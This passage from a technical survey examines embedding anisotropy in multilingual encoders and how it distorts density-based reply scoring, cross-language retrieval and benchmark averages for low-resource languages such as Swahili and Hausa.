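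Anisotropy can also arise without such outlier dimensions. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that one dimension supplied 38.5% of the average similarity in English BERT. No dimension supplied more than about 4% in mBERT, yet its vectors were still crowded. Hämmerl and colleagues did find outliers in mBERT, but they used another version of the model and first averaged the token vectors into sentence vectors. The cause of outliers is also unsettled. One proposal is that they come from the vectors that mark each token's position in the text, but Rajaee and Pilehvar doubt this because mBERT uses those vectors too.

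Researchers also disagree about the role of the architecture in this crowding. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) identifies self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, as one cause. A paper by Machina and Mercer from the same year is titled *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*.

Sharing one model among many languages may add to the crowding. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared 20 models trained on only English or only Spanish with 4 multilingual models. Token vectors from the same sentence were more crowded in the multilingual models, especially in later layers, even after subtracting the average. But the two groups of models also differed in other ways, and both English and Spanish have plenty of training text.

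### Differences between languages

Hämmerl and colleagues provided the early evidence on sentence vectors. They compared random pairs of Wikipedia sentences in six languages using XLM-R, mBERT and a multilingual Sentence-BERT, an encoder derived from XLM-R by training on translated sentences. The table gives the mean cosine similarity of the pairs in the final layer.

| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | Sundanese | Swahili |
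|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| mBERT | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

XLM-R's embeddings were so crowded that no difference between languages was visible. Training on sentence pairs spread embeddings out, but much less in Swahili than in English. These models are several years old, so the figures shouldn't be read as estimates for current encoders.

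Data size can't fully explain the table, because Sundanese had even less training text than Swahili and a much lower score. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that poor data or tokenization may be responsible, and speculate that the Swahili used to train Sentence-BERT was bad. The Wikipedia samples also weren't translations of one another. If the Swahili sample held many short articles written to the same pattern, the sentences themselves were more alike. Sadab and Sakhawat note that differences between languages in their own data could also reflect topic or style.

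Rajaee and Pilehvar had already measured token vectors in mBERT on the same Wikipedia data and found almost no difference between languages, with a mean cosine of 0.24 in English, 0.25 in Sundanese and 0.27 in Swahili. Part of the discrepancy may come from pooling. Averaging many token vectors keeps what they share and cancels some of the rest, so sentence vectors are more alike than token vectors. A language whose words split into more tokens could look more crowded at the sentence level even if its token vectors are not. The two studies also used different versions of mBERT, so comparing them can't show whether pooling contributes to the discrepancy.

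In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (August 2026), Meyer and Buys used more languages and better-matched text. They ran the FLORES sentences, which are translated into all 30 of their languages, through nine open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. At each layer, they computed the mean cosine from 1,000 random pairs of token vectors and IsoScore from 5,000 vectors. The models' developers don't disclose their training data, so Meyer and Buys estimated each language's share from MADLAD-400, a large web corpus with over 200 billion characters each of English and Spanish but under 100 million each of Oromo and Wolof.

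The table gives the rank correlation between a language's data size and the geometry of its embeddings. A negative value for cosine or a positive value for IsoScore means that languages with less data have more crowded embeddings.

| Model | Cosine, a quarter of the way up | Cosine, halfway | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, halfway | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.88 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
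| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.90 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.73 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.78 | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

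The final layer is the only one where scarce data goes with more crowding on both measures in all nine models. In Llama and Qwen, the cosine pattern is strong well before the final layer. In Gemma, the higher-resource languages are more crowded a quarter of the way through the layers, and the final-layer correlations are weak. With 30 languages, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance, so the two values of 0.25 for the largest Gemma model are weak evidence. Meyer and Buys note that Gemma 3 is also the strongest of the three families across languages, which suggests that broader training narrows the gap. Gemma also has a larger vocabulary and applies extra normalisation within each layer, either of which could change the geometry.

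The choice of languages complicates the comparison. The 13 with the most data are Turkish and 12 European languages, and the other 17 are African. These groups differ in grammar, in how their words split into tokens and probably in the quality of their web text. If crowding separated the two groups perfectly but had no relation to data size within either, its correlation with data size would still be about 0.74 in absolute value. The final-layer cosine correlations exceed this for Llama but not for Qwen, so for Llama, data size probably matters within the groups too.

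Only Amharic's geometry consistently differed from what its data size would predict, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script, Ge'ez. All the other languages in the study use Latin letters, and Amharic shares no tokens with them. The link with data size holds among the Latin-script languages, but one exception isn't enough to predict what happens in Bangla or in Hindi written in Devanagari.

These are also token vectors from models that predict text, not sentence embeddings. Some encoders start from such models, as Qwen3-Embedding does from Qwen3, and contrastive training then pushes unrelated texts apart. It may push them apart less in languages with few training pairs. The Sentence-BERT figures are consistent with this, but comparing 30 languages in current sentence encoders would be a much better test.

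### What crowding does to a density score

The 2023 Sentence-BERT figures show how the problem could reach DGRO. Between embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is $2(1-\cos)$, so the logarithm of the kernel in the density formula is

$$\log K_\sigma=-\frac{1-\cos(x,x_j)}{\sigma^2}.$$

An exact match has a log-kernel of 0. With a bandwidth of 1, the log-kernel of an average unrelated pair of texts is $-(1-0.17)=-0.83$ in English and $-(1-0.59)=-0.41$ in Swahili, so the gap between a perfect match and an irrelevant reply is about half as large in Swahili. The corresponding kernel values are 1 for a perfect match, 0.44 for an irrelevant English reply, and 0.66 for an irrelevant Swahili reply.

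This shrinkage does no damage by itself, because the median heuristic adjusts the bandwidth instead of fixing it at 1. The average squared distance is 1.66 in English and 0.82 in Swahili, and $\sigma^2$ will be near the corresponding value in a forum that uses only one of these languages. In both cases an average unrelated pair lies about 0.5 below an exact match, so the heuristic corrects for the shrinkage. The correction isn't perfect, because it matches only one typical distance, not the shape of the whole distribution.

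A shared offset is harmless too if the encoder leaves its embeddings at their original lengths. Moving the four texts in the earlier example sideways changed their cosines drastically but not the distances between them. But many encoders rescale their embeddings to length 1. After rescaling, the moved texts lie at $(1,0)$, $(0.95,0.32)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.95,-0.32)$. The distances have shrunk, and two texts that were on opposite sides now coincide because they differed only along the direction of the offset. In an encoder with hundreds of dimensions, losing one direction matters much less, so the main effect is shrinkage, which the median heuristic can largely reverse.

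Changing the bandwidth can't help if crowding shrinks the useful differences but not the noise, because it rescales both together. Suppose a fitting English reply is on average 0.20 more similar to the accepted replies than a poor one is, and that accidents of wording add normally distributed noise to this gap with a standard deviation of 0.15. The fitting reply would then score higher 91% of the time. If crowding halved the gap to 0.10 but didn't change the noise, that figure would fall to 75%. If the noise also halved, it would stay at 91%. Gerard and Volkova tested no low-resource language, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

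The risk is greater when one pool holds several languages. For example, a forum might be mostly in English, so that $\sigma^2$ is about 1.66, but have a post whose reference set is half English and half Swahili. If every candidate is equally far from the replies in the other language, only the replies in its own language affect the order.

| Candidate | Cosine with accepted replies in its own language | Log-kernel | Kernel |
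|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, in English | 0.17 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| Fairly close, in English | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Irrelevant, in Swahili | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant Swahili reply gets the highest score only because all Swahili texts lie close together. DPO would then train the model to prefer it to an English reply that fits fairly well. If the reference set held few Swahili replies, this advantage would disappear, and a Swahili candidate's score would depend mainly on its distance from the English replies. Crowding can therefore help or hurt a minority language, depending on how many of its replies are in the reference set. In both cases, the ranking partly reflects a reply's language rather than how well it fits.

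Uneven variance causes a different problem, which can occur even in a single language. The average squared distance between two random embeddings is twice their total variance. If two components account for 98% of the variance, as in some layers of Qwen3-8B, they also account for 98% of the average squared distance. A density score computed in such a layer would depend almost entirely on those two components, so a difference in politeness that appeared only in the other components would hardly affect it. Changing the bandwidth doesn't help, because it rescales all directions equally. An outlier dimension has the same effect if its value varies a lot from text to text, but a large, constant value only adds another offset.

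### Evidence that crowding can be harmless

Some models with very crowded embeddings work well across languages. Holmström and colleagues trained 21 language models on five tasks in English and tested them on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B averaged 0.67 and 0.65, although both had a mean cosine of 0.99 and needed only two components to explain 98% of the variance in their embeddings. XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702 components and scored 0.55. OPT-6.7B needed even more and scored 0.41.

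The comparison doesn't show that crowding helps. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion, mostly English, and this difference probably matters far more than geometry. All the languages tested also have plenty of training text. Training on a task lets a model learn to use directions with little variance, whereas DGRO uses the distances unchanged. This can matter a lot, as in Blair and colleagues' experiment with opinions, where a learned linear map recovered stances that ordinary distance had missed.

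Other evidence has similar limits. Sadab and Sakhawat trained classifiers to recognise emotions from the embeddings of each of their five encoders and found no significant correlation between accuracy and mean cosine (−0.48). They write that they can find no sense in which the differences in anisotropy matter, but with only five encoders, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.88 to be significant. Trott and Rivière tested how well models distinguish meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" as an animal and as meat. Isotropy alone explained little of the variation in performance, and the number of tokens a word splits into explained much more. When they considered all the factors together, greater isotropy did go with better performance.

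Forcing embeddings to spread out doesn't reliably improve them. When Hämmerl and colleagues applied whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions, to multilingual Sentence-BERT, the model matched slightly more sentences with their translations but agreed less with human ratings of similarity. Meyer and Buys got marginal gains at best from training that penalised crowding in African languages. In theory, spreading embeddings out could also undermine DGRO, which works only if accepted replies cluster. Holmström and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mickus and colleagues for the point that an isotropic space can't also have clusters.

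## Same-language and English preference in nearest-neighbour search

Crowding describes how close together the texts of one language lie. In a forum with two languages, search results also depend on where the posts in each language lie relative to each other. If an encoder places Hausa posts in one region and English posts in another, the nearest neighbours of a Hausa post will mostly be other Hausa posts, including posts on unrelated topics.

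### The language signal

Averaging the embeddings of many texts in one language largely cancels out what each of them says. The result is a vector $m_L$ that mostly reflects the language $L$. Each embedding is then this average plus a remainder that carries whatever sets the text apart from others in its language, including its meaning. For one text in language $L$ with remainder $r$ and another in language $M$ with remainder $r'$, both with embeddings of length 1,

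$$\cos=(m_L+r)\cdot(m_M+r')=m_L\cdot m_M+m_L\cdot r'+r\cdot m_M+r\cdot r'.$$

The remainders in each language average to zero over many texts, so the two middle terms do too. That leaves a language part, $m_L\cdot m_M$, and a meaning part, $r\cdot r'$.

*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "language signal" for the information in an embedding that identifies the text's language. The language average is its simplest form. The signal can cause same-language preference, where a search ranks texts in the query's language above more relevant texts in other languages.

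Suppose the language part of the similarity score is 0.40 for two texts in the same language and 0.10 for two in different languages, and the meaning part is 0.25 for a text and its translation.

| Text compared with the query | Language part | Meaning part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, same language | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated, same language | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Translation of the query | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
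| Unrelated, other language | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The unrelated text outranks the translation. A text in the other language can outrank one in the query's language only if its meaning part is at least 0.30 higher.

A better match between the remainders of translated texts would prevent this error even if the language averages stayed apart. With a language part of 0.40, the remainders have an average squared length of 0.60, so a translation with the same remainder as the query would have a meaning part of about 0.60 and a cosine of 0.70, well above that of the unrelated text. The error occurs only when there is both a gap between the language averages and a poor match between the remainders. Languages with few translated training pairs probably have worse matches.

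The language part is easy to measure because it is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. Within one language, this mean also measures crowding.

### Tests with a mixed-language pool

A search test with documents in only one language cannot reveal this error. The language part of the score is the same for every document, so it does not affect their order, even if the queries are in another language. An encoder could do well at searching Hausa documents with either Hausa or English queries and still fail in a forum that contains both languages.

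A test can reveal the error only if it uses a mixed-language pool (a single searchable collection with documents in several languages) and the correct answers are spread across languages. If every query's only correct answer were in the query's own language, the language signal would raise that answer's ranking and improve the score.

Kim and colleagues built such a pool from Belebele, a set of reading passages and questions translated into many languages. They took 488 passages in ten languages, which gave 4,880 documents, and searched them with 900 questions in each language. Every question had ten correct answers, namely the same passage in all ten languages.

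They then tested multilingual-e5-large, the largest of the multilingual E5 encoders, on the Chinese questions. For each question, they took the top 20 results, removed every correct passage and counted the remaining passages in each language. On average, 17.0 were in Chinese and 0.4 were in the nine other languages combined.

The pool held equally many passages in each language, so if the search had ignored language, about 1.7 of these 17.4 wrong passages would have been in Chinese. The content of the wrong passages can't explain the result, because each was also in the pool in nine other languages and almost none of those translations reached the top 20. The top 20 had room for all ten correct passages, but the search found only 2.6 of them on average.

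Chinese is one of the worst cases. Kim and colleagues report nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant texts rank nearer the top. Chinese questions scored 0.34, compared with 0.73 for English, 0.69 for Spanish and 0.49 for Arabic. Suppressing the language signal raised the Chinese score to 0.69. Russian scored even lower than Chinese at first, at 0.27, but the language signal is probably not the main reason, since suppressing it raised the score only to 0.28. On a second set of questions, Russian scored 0.80 without any correction.

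All ten languages have plenty of training text, so these results don't show how strong the preference is in a language like Hausa or Oromo.

### Differences between encoders

*What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared five multilingual encoders on mixed-language pools. It also included BM25, an older search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and so strongly favours the query's language.

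Multilingual E5 returned documents in the query's language almost as disproportionately as BM25 did, although it was one of the better encoders at finding the correct document. Nomic Embed v2, an encoder trained for search across languages, returned documents almost evenly across languages. XLM-R, which has no training for search, had a strong bias towards the query's language. When the correct document was in another language, XLM-R returned too many documents in English and, surprisingly, Vietnamese, and too few in Chinese and Russian.

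Two of their collections differ in whether any documents are in the query's language. In the Large-Scale collection, all queries are in English and all documents are in other languages, so no document can benefit from matching the query's language. In CLIRMatrix, the pool includes documents in the query's language, but the one labelled correct is always in a different language. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the correct document was among the top 100 results.

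| Encoder | Large-Scale | CLIRMatrix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v2 | 98.3 | 82.6 | −15.7 |
| Multilingual E5 | 93.8 | 48.3 | −45.5 |
| LaBSE | 93.5 | 21.4 | −72.1 |
| mmBERT | 30.3 | 6.0 | −24.3 |
| XLM-R | 4.3 | 1.0 | −3.3 |

Every encoder did worse when the search included documents in the query's language, and Nomic, the least biased, declined much less than multilingual E5 or LaBSE. Same-language preference would produce this pattern, but it may explain only part of the drop, because the datasets also use different kinds of queries. Large-Scale uses whole sentences, while CLIRMatrix uses article titles such as "Finland", which give an encoder less information.

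Japanese queries with correct documents in English provide a cleaner comparison, because the correct documents did not change when Goworek and colleagues translated the other documents in CLIRMatrix into English. Results for this pair still improved. The researchers attribute the gain to the competing documents, which had sometimes outranked the correct ones before translation.

### The query's language or English

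A search can also favour English documents whatever language the query is in. Distinguishing this from same-language preference requires non-English queries, because both preferences raise the ranking of English documents when the query is in English.

The language averages show how the two biases combine. Let $m_E$ be the average for English and $m_A$ the average for Arabic. For an English query, English documents have an advantage over equally relevant Arabic ones of

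$$\|m_E\|^2-m_E\cdot m_A.$$

For an Arabic query, Arabic documents have an advantage of

$$\|m_A\|^2-m_E\cdot m_A.$$

The two advantages add up to $\|m_E-m_A\|^2$, which is never negative, so on average over the two query languages, the mean vectors favour the query's language or have no effect. English preference appears as a difference between the two advantages. If $\|m_E\|^2=0.50$, $\|m_A\|^2=0.20$ and $m_E\cdot m_A=0.30$, English documents lead by 0.20 for an English query and 0.10 for an Arabic one, so speakers of both languages see too much English.

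Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, ran an experiment that can separate the two. They used 390 laws of the United Arab Emirates and a smaller set of government travel pages, all available in both Arabic and English. They kept each document in only one language, chosen at random, and generated about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on the travel pages, each also in a randomly chosen language. The language of a question therefore did not predict the language of the document containing its answer.

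The table shows how often, in percent, the top 20 results included a passage with the answer. The last two columns are differences between averages of these figures. "Match" is the advantage of having the question and document in the same language, and "English" is the advantage of English documents over Arabic ones.

| Collection and encoder | Arabic question, Arabic document | Arabic question, English document | English question, Arabic document | English question, English document | Match | English |
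|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, BGE-M3 | 92 | 89 | 56 | 86 | 17 | 14 |
| Laws, multilingual E5 | 88 | 51 | 41 | 88 | 42 | 5 |
| Travel, BGE-M3 | 93 | 91 | 79 | 93 | 8 | 6 |
| Travel, multilingual E5 | 90 | 55 | 64 | 95 | 33 | −2 |

Multilingual E5 shows a strong preference for the question's language and little or none for English. This is consistent with the removal test, where its wrong results for Chinese questions included an average of 0.001 English passages per search, compared with 0.216 Portuguese ones. BGE-M3 has both biases to a roughly equal degree. They nearly cancel for Arabic questions and reinforce each other for English ones, so English speakers often miss answers that exist only in Arabic, while Arabic speakers find most answers that exist only in English.

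Amiraz and colleagues also repeated the searches using only documents in the same language as the answer. The large gaps almost disappeared, even when the question was in the other language. Both encoders could therefore match an Arabic question to an English passage, but they compared English passages with Arabic ones badly, as expected from the worked example. Taking the ten best passages from each language raised the overall success rate by about 20 points for multilingual E5 and 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3.

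A search that misses the right passage can be worse than no search at all. On the legal questions, a chatbot using the search results answered correctly 79% of the time when the search had found the answer, but only about 10% when it hadn't. Without any documents, it answered 21% to 27% of questions correctly. The comparison isn't exact, since the questions where the search failed may also have been harder.

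### Hubs

Some texts turn up in search results for reasons unrelated to language or relevance. A hub is a text that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. To find hubs, researchers run a search for every text in a collection and count how many of these searches return text $i$ in their top $k$. This count, $N_k(i)$, averages exactly $k$, because $n$ searches fill $kn$ places and there are $n$ texts to fill them. In a collection with hubs, a few texts have very high counts and many have a count of zero. Radovanović and colleagues, who studied the problem in detail in 2010, measured the imbalance by the skewness of the counts:

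$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{N_k(i)-k}{s}\right)^3,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the counts. It is 0 when high and low counts balance and rises as a few texts take more of the places.

Crowding helps produce hubs. Suppose the embeddings of 100 unrelated texts all have a component of 0.6 in one shared direction, and the remaining parts, each of length 0.8, are orthogonal to one another. Any two of these texts have a cosine of $0.6^2=0.36$. The embedding of a text with no specific content might lie entirely along the shared direction. Its cosine with each of the 100 texts would then be 0.6, so it would be the nearest neighbour of all of them.

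A hub can distort DGRO in two places. If a stored post is a hub, the context search will select it repeatedly, and the reply to it will influence scores in many unrelated conversations. A candidate reply can also behave like a hub, because density is an average over all replies in the reference set. With the embeddings above, most pairs of replies have a squared distance of 1.28, so the median heuristic sets $\sigma^2=1.28$.

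| Candidate | Cosine with accepted replies | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.60 with all of them | 0.73 |
| Specific | 0.90 with a fifth of them, 0.36 with the rest | 0.67 |

The bland reply scores higher, and the specific one would have to match about 40% of the reference set this closely to overtake it. DGRO is meant to reward typical replies, and members sometimes do want a bland reply, but the calculation doesn't measure what they want. "Thanks for sharing" could score just as well in a forum whose moderators delete such replies as clutter, as long as the embeddings of the replies they keep have this geometry.

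*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) provides evidence of hub-like behaviour. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues used multilingual E5 to match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. On a test set of 1,239 pairs of posts and claims, the search ranked a correct claim first 38.8% of the time.

A fragment of JavaScript, apparently left in the database by mistake, was the top result for 12 posts, more than any other item. A claim about a new Australian law was next, with six, and a bare link to a Google Drive file came first for five. A genuine claim can be the top result for several posts because they all repeat it, but that is unlikely to explain why the code ranked first so often.

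The fragment's average cosine similarity with those 12 posts was 0.81, which is low for multilingual E5, whose top results mostly ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. The fragment therefore seems to have ranked first for posts that had no close match. DGRO could have the same problem when a post has no good match in the store.

Vykopal and colleagues call this retrieval bias, and calling the fragment a hub is an interpretation of their counts. Hubs are also a known problem in search for low-resource languages. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (Chen, Kedzie and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for searching Somali, Swahili and Tagalog text with English queries, and describes reducing hubs as one of its benefits. The method uses word embeddings, so the results may not carry over to sentence encoders.

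### Which documents chatbots use

Two studies found that distances between embeddings don't reliably predict which documents a chatbot uses once it has them, which suggests that these biases don't come only from those distances.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six language models a question, several relevant documents and a sentence that one of them supported. Each model had to cite the supporting document. The researchers changed the language of that document and kept everything else in English.

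All six models cited the document less accurately when it was not in English. Accuracy dropped by an average of 9 percentage points for French and 24 for Swahili. Between English and Swahili, it fell from 67% to 53% for the smallest Llama model and from 60% to 22% for Aya 23, a model designed for many languages.

Ki and colleagues then used LaBSE to measure the similarity between each question and the document the model should have cited. For English questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.579 with English documents and between 0.577 and 0.589 with documents in the other languages. The difference was not statistically significant, so LaBSE similarity cannot explain why the models favoured English.

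For questions in other languages, similarity was higher for documents in the question's language (0.637 to 0.654) than for English ones (0.571 to 0.601). In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, the models also cited most accurately when the right document was in the question's language and the others were in English. LaBSE's bias is close to the reverse of BGE-M3's, which was strong for English questions and nearly absent for Arabic ones. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the encoder as well as the language.

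*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on documents that contradict each other. Each model received an English document and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali that gave a different version of the same fact. On average, the models gave the non-English document's version 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that document's language than when it was in English. This preference persisted when the researchers swapped the two versions. They found no significant association between its strength and embedding similarity.

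Neither result contradicts the evidence about search. The models were given all the documents, whereas an encoder's biases affect which documents a model receives. A language model also processes text through its own layers, without access to LaBSE's vectors. But the two studies suggest that correcting an encoder would not remove all language preference, because the language model has its own. This also applies to DGRO, because it trains a language model on pairs the encoder has ranked.

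### Similar posts in a bilingual community

Gerard and Volkova did not test DGRO in a community that uses two languages, so its behaviour there can only be inferred. The search for similar contexts is an ordinary nearest-neighbour search in a mixed-language pool, so it should show the same errors if the encoder has them.

A hypothetical forum stores 10,000 posts, 200 in Hausa and the rest in English. A member writes in Hausa about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Dozens of English posts deal with the same problem, but an encoder with a strong same-language preference fills all 150 nearest-neighbour places with Hausa posts, which is three quarters of the forum's Hausa posts on any subject. The accepted replies in the reference set are then little more than a sample of Hausa replies in general.

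In the English subreddits, average accuracy was 64% with replies to similar posts but only 57% with random ones, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the bias could remove. If Hausa followed the same pattern, the search would lose about half of its small advantage over guessing. The bias would mostly harm the smaller language and hardly affect members who write in English, because 9,800 posts are enough to supply 150 relevant ones.

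English preference would cause a different problem. With an encoder that behaved like BGE-M3, a search from a Hausa post would return similar posts in both languages, but a search from an English post would return almost only English ones. Accepted replies by English speakers would then influence how the model answers Hausa speakers, but Hausa speakers' replies would have little influence on how it answers English speakers. If English replies dominated the reference set, a good Hausa candidate could also be penalised for its language, as candidate C was in the earlier example. A message that mixes the two languages could show either pattern.

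Same-language neighbours are sometimes more useful than neighbours in other languages. In a search for facts, a passage in another language is just as good if it contains the answer. But Hausa speakers in the forum may greet, joke or give advice in ways that its English speakers don't, and replies in Hausa are then a better guide to Hausa speakers' norms. An encoder with a strong language signal would keep the two sets of norms apart, but it would separate the languages just as strongly in a forum where everyone shares the same customs, because the strength of the separation comes from the encoder's training and not from the forum's members.

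## What embedding benchmarks show for low-resource languages

Anyone choosing an encoder for a forum in Hausa or Lao would probably start with a benchmark, a set of tests for scoring encoders. Benchmarks now list hundreds of languages, but most of those languages have only one test, usually matching translations, which has little to do with how people in a forum treat one another.

### Four kinds of test

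Most tests belong to one of a few types, with scores that usually run from 0 to 100.

| Test | What a good encoder does | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Translation matching (bitext mining) | Puts a sentence closest to its own translation | Distances |
| Retrieval | Puts a question close to the passage that answers it | Distances |
| Clustering | Puts texts on the same topic together | Distances |
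| Classification | Keeps the information that separates one label from another | A simple classifier trained on labelled embeddings |

A classifier, like Blair and colleagues' learned map, can use directions that hardly affect distance. The other three tests use distances unchanged, as DGRO does. Clustering is probably the closest to what DGRO needs, because both rely on texts of the same kind lying close together and neither has labels to correct an encoder's mistakes.

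The largest collection is *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 500 tests in over 250 languages, or over 1,000 languages counting those that appear only in translation matching. Its main multilingual benchmark uses 132 of these tests, and smaller benchmarks cover the languages of Europe and India.

The Indian results show how much the type of test matters. One of the encoders was all-mpnet-base, the English encoder that DGRO uses by default.

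| Test in Indian languages | all-mpnet-base | multilingual-e5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Translation matching | 3.7 | 77.7 |
| Retrieval | 12.9 | 82.6 |
| Clustering | 4.0 | 25.6 |
| Classification | 45.2 | 64.7 |

The English encoder fails almost completely on the tests that use distances. Its classification score holds up better, partly because guesses are more likely to be right when there are only a few labels. The classifier may also use numbers, borrowed English words or the length of a text. DGRO has no classifier that could use these cues. Its search for similar posts is a retrieval task, so the default encoder would probably return many irrelevant posts in a Hindi or Tamil forum.

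### How averages hide languages

English appears in 290 of MMTEB's tests and Swahili in 15. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) found that 798 of the 1,037 languages on the MMTEB leaderboard had only one dataset. They point out that a plain average favours the languages and tasks with the most datasets.

The overall average barely changes when an encoder gets much worse in one language. Suppose its score in that language falls by 40 points. If two of the 132 tests cover only that language, the overall average falls by 0.6 points. If the language instead shares a single test with 49 others, the average falls by 0.006 points.

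Encoders with similar multilingual averages can score very differently on African languages. The first EmbeddingGemma has a multilingual average of 61.15, about 2 points below the 63.2 that Enevoldsen and colleagues report for mE5-large-instruct, a version of multilingual-e5-large further trained on written task instructions. On a set of tests in nine African languages, EmbeddingGemma scores 29.1 and mE5-large-instruct scores 62.0.

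Researchers sometimes leave out languages that an encoder doesn't support. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All*, a 2026 comparison of eight encoders in 12 Indian languages, averages each encoder's scores over its supported languages only. Three of the eight support just Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu. This avoids penalizing encoders for languages their developers never claimed to support, but a reader can't use the average to judge how well an encoder handles Assamese.

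When a language has few tests, a single bad one can also distort its results. Tetum, a language of Timor-Leste with about 1.3 million speakers, has four datasets in *SEA-BED*, a benchmark for Southeast Asia. Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2025) found that one encoder scored 30.9 on the human-made Tetum data and 99.2 on the machine-generated data. The machine-generated set tested little more than the ability to recognise which language a text was in.

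Translated tests have their own problems. MMTEB's main benchmark excludes machine translations but allows human ones, and some of its tests copy their labels from the English originals. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that this may favour encoders trained on English or translated text. Machine translation is even riskier in small languages. Ponwitayarat and colleagues found Thai characters mixed into Google's Burmese translations. *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity*, published in November 2026, uses the same 1,500 translated sentence pairs in each of ten Indian languages and recommends supplementing such data with judgments made in the languages themselves.

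### African languages: translations and abuse

Uemura and colleagues built AfriMTEB to fill some of these gaps. It covers 59 African languages with 38 datasets. Its hate speech and emotion tests each include 14 African languages, where MMTEB had none. Coverage still ranges from 2 to 56 languages per task, so they also made a smaller version, AfriMTEB-Lite, which runs almost every test in the same nine languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

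The table gives Lite scores for six of the 16 encoders tested. Translation matching uses the FLORES sentences. The intent test involves identifying what a short request is for, such as freezing a bank account or playing music. In the hate-speech test, a classifier labels each post as hateful, abusive or neutral.

| Encoder | Translation matching | Retrieval | Clustering | Intent | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
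| mmBERT-base | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 72.5 | 48.2 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 12.2 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.3 | 68.3 | 20.9 | 67.7 | 50.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 21.0 | 75.4 | 50.1 |
| Gemini embedding-001 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 34.6 | 83.9 | 55.0 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 91.4 | 75.7 | 43.9 | 75.5 | 51.5 |

Across all 16 encoders, translation matching scores range from 1.8 to 91.4, while hate speech scores range from 45.4 to 55.0. Encoders that match translations well tend to rank higher on hate speech, with a rank correlation of about 0.57, but their hate speech scores are only slightly higher. mE5-large-instruct beats mmBERT by 90 points in translation matching and by 3 in hate speech. Training mE5-large-instruct further on translated pairs, which produced AfriE5, raised its hate speech score by only 0.2 points.

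The two tests require different knowledge. To match a sentence with its translation, an encoder mostly has to represent what the sentence is about. Whether the sentence is abusive can depend on who uses a word and in what tone. For example, a nickname for people from a certain town might be affectionate in one forum and a slur in another, but have the same English translation in both.

The embeddings may contain this information despite the low scores. Inconsistent labels could also lower scores, and Uemura and colleagues say that several of their datasets contain noise from crowd workers. Scores also vary more between languages than between encoders. For example, mE5-large-instruct scores 67.1 on Swahili hate speech and 40.2 on Xhosa. Each language has its own posts, so the Xhosa set may be harder. Still, the same encoder scores 92.6 on Xhosa translation matching, so a moderator who saw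 only that score would not expect it to do poorly on hate speech. DGRO would have to separate abusive replies from welcome ones without the labels the classifier had, so it would be surprising if it did better.

mmBERT's scores show the opposite mismatch. Its distances are almost useless for finding translations, yet a classifier trained on its embeddings recognises intents nearly as well as one trained on mE5-large-instruct's. The information is there, but distance doesn't reflect it.

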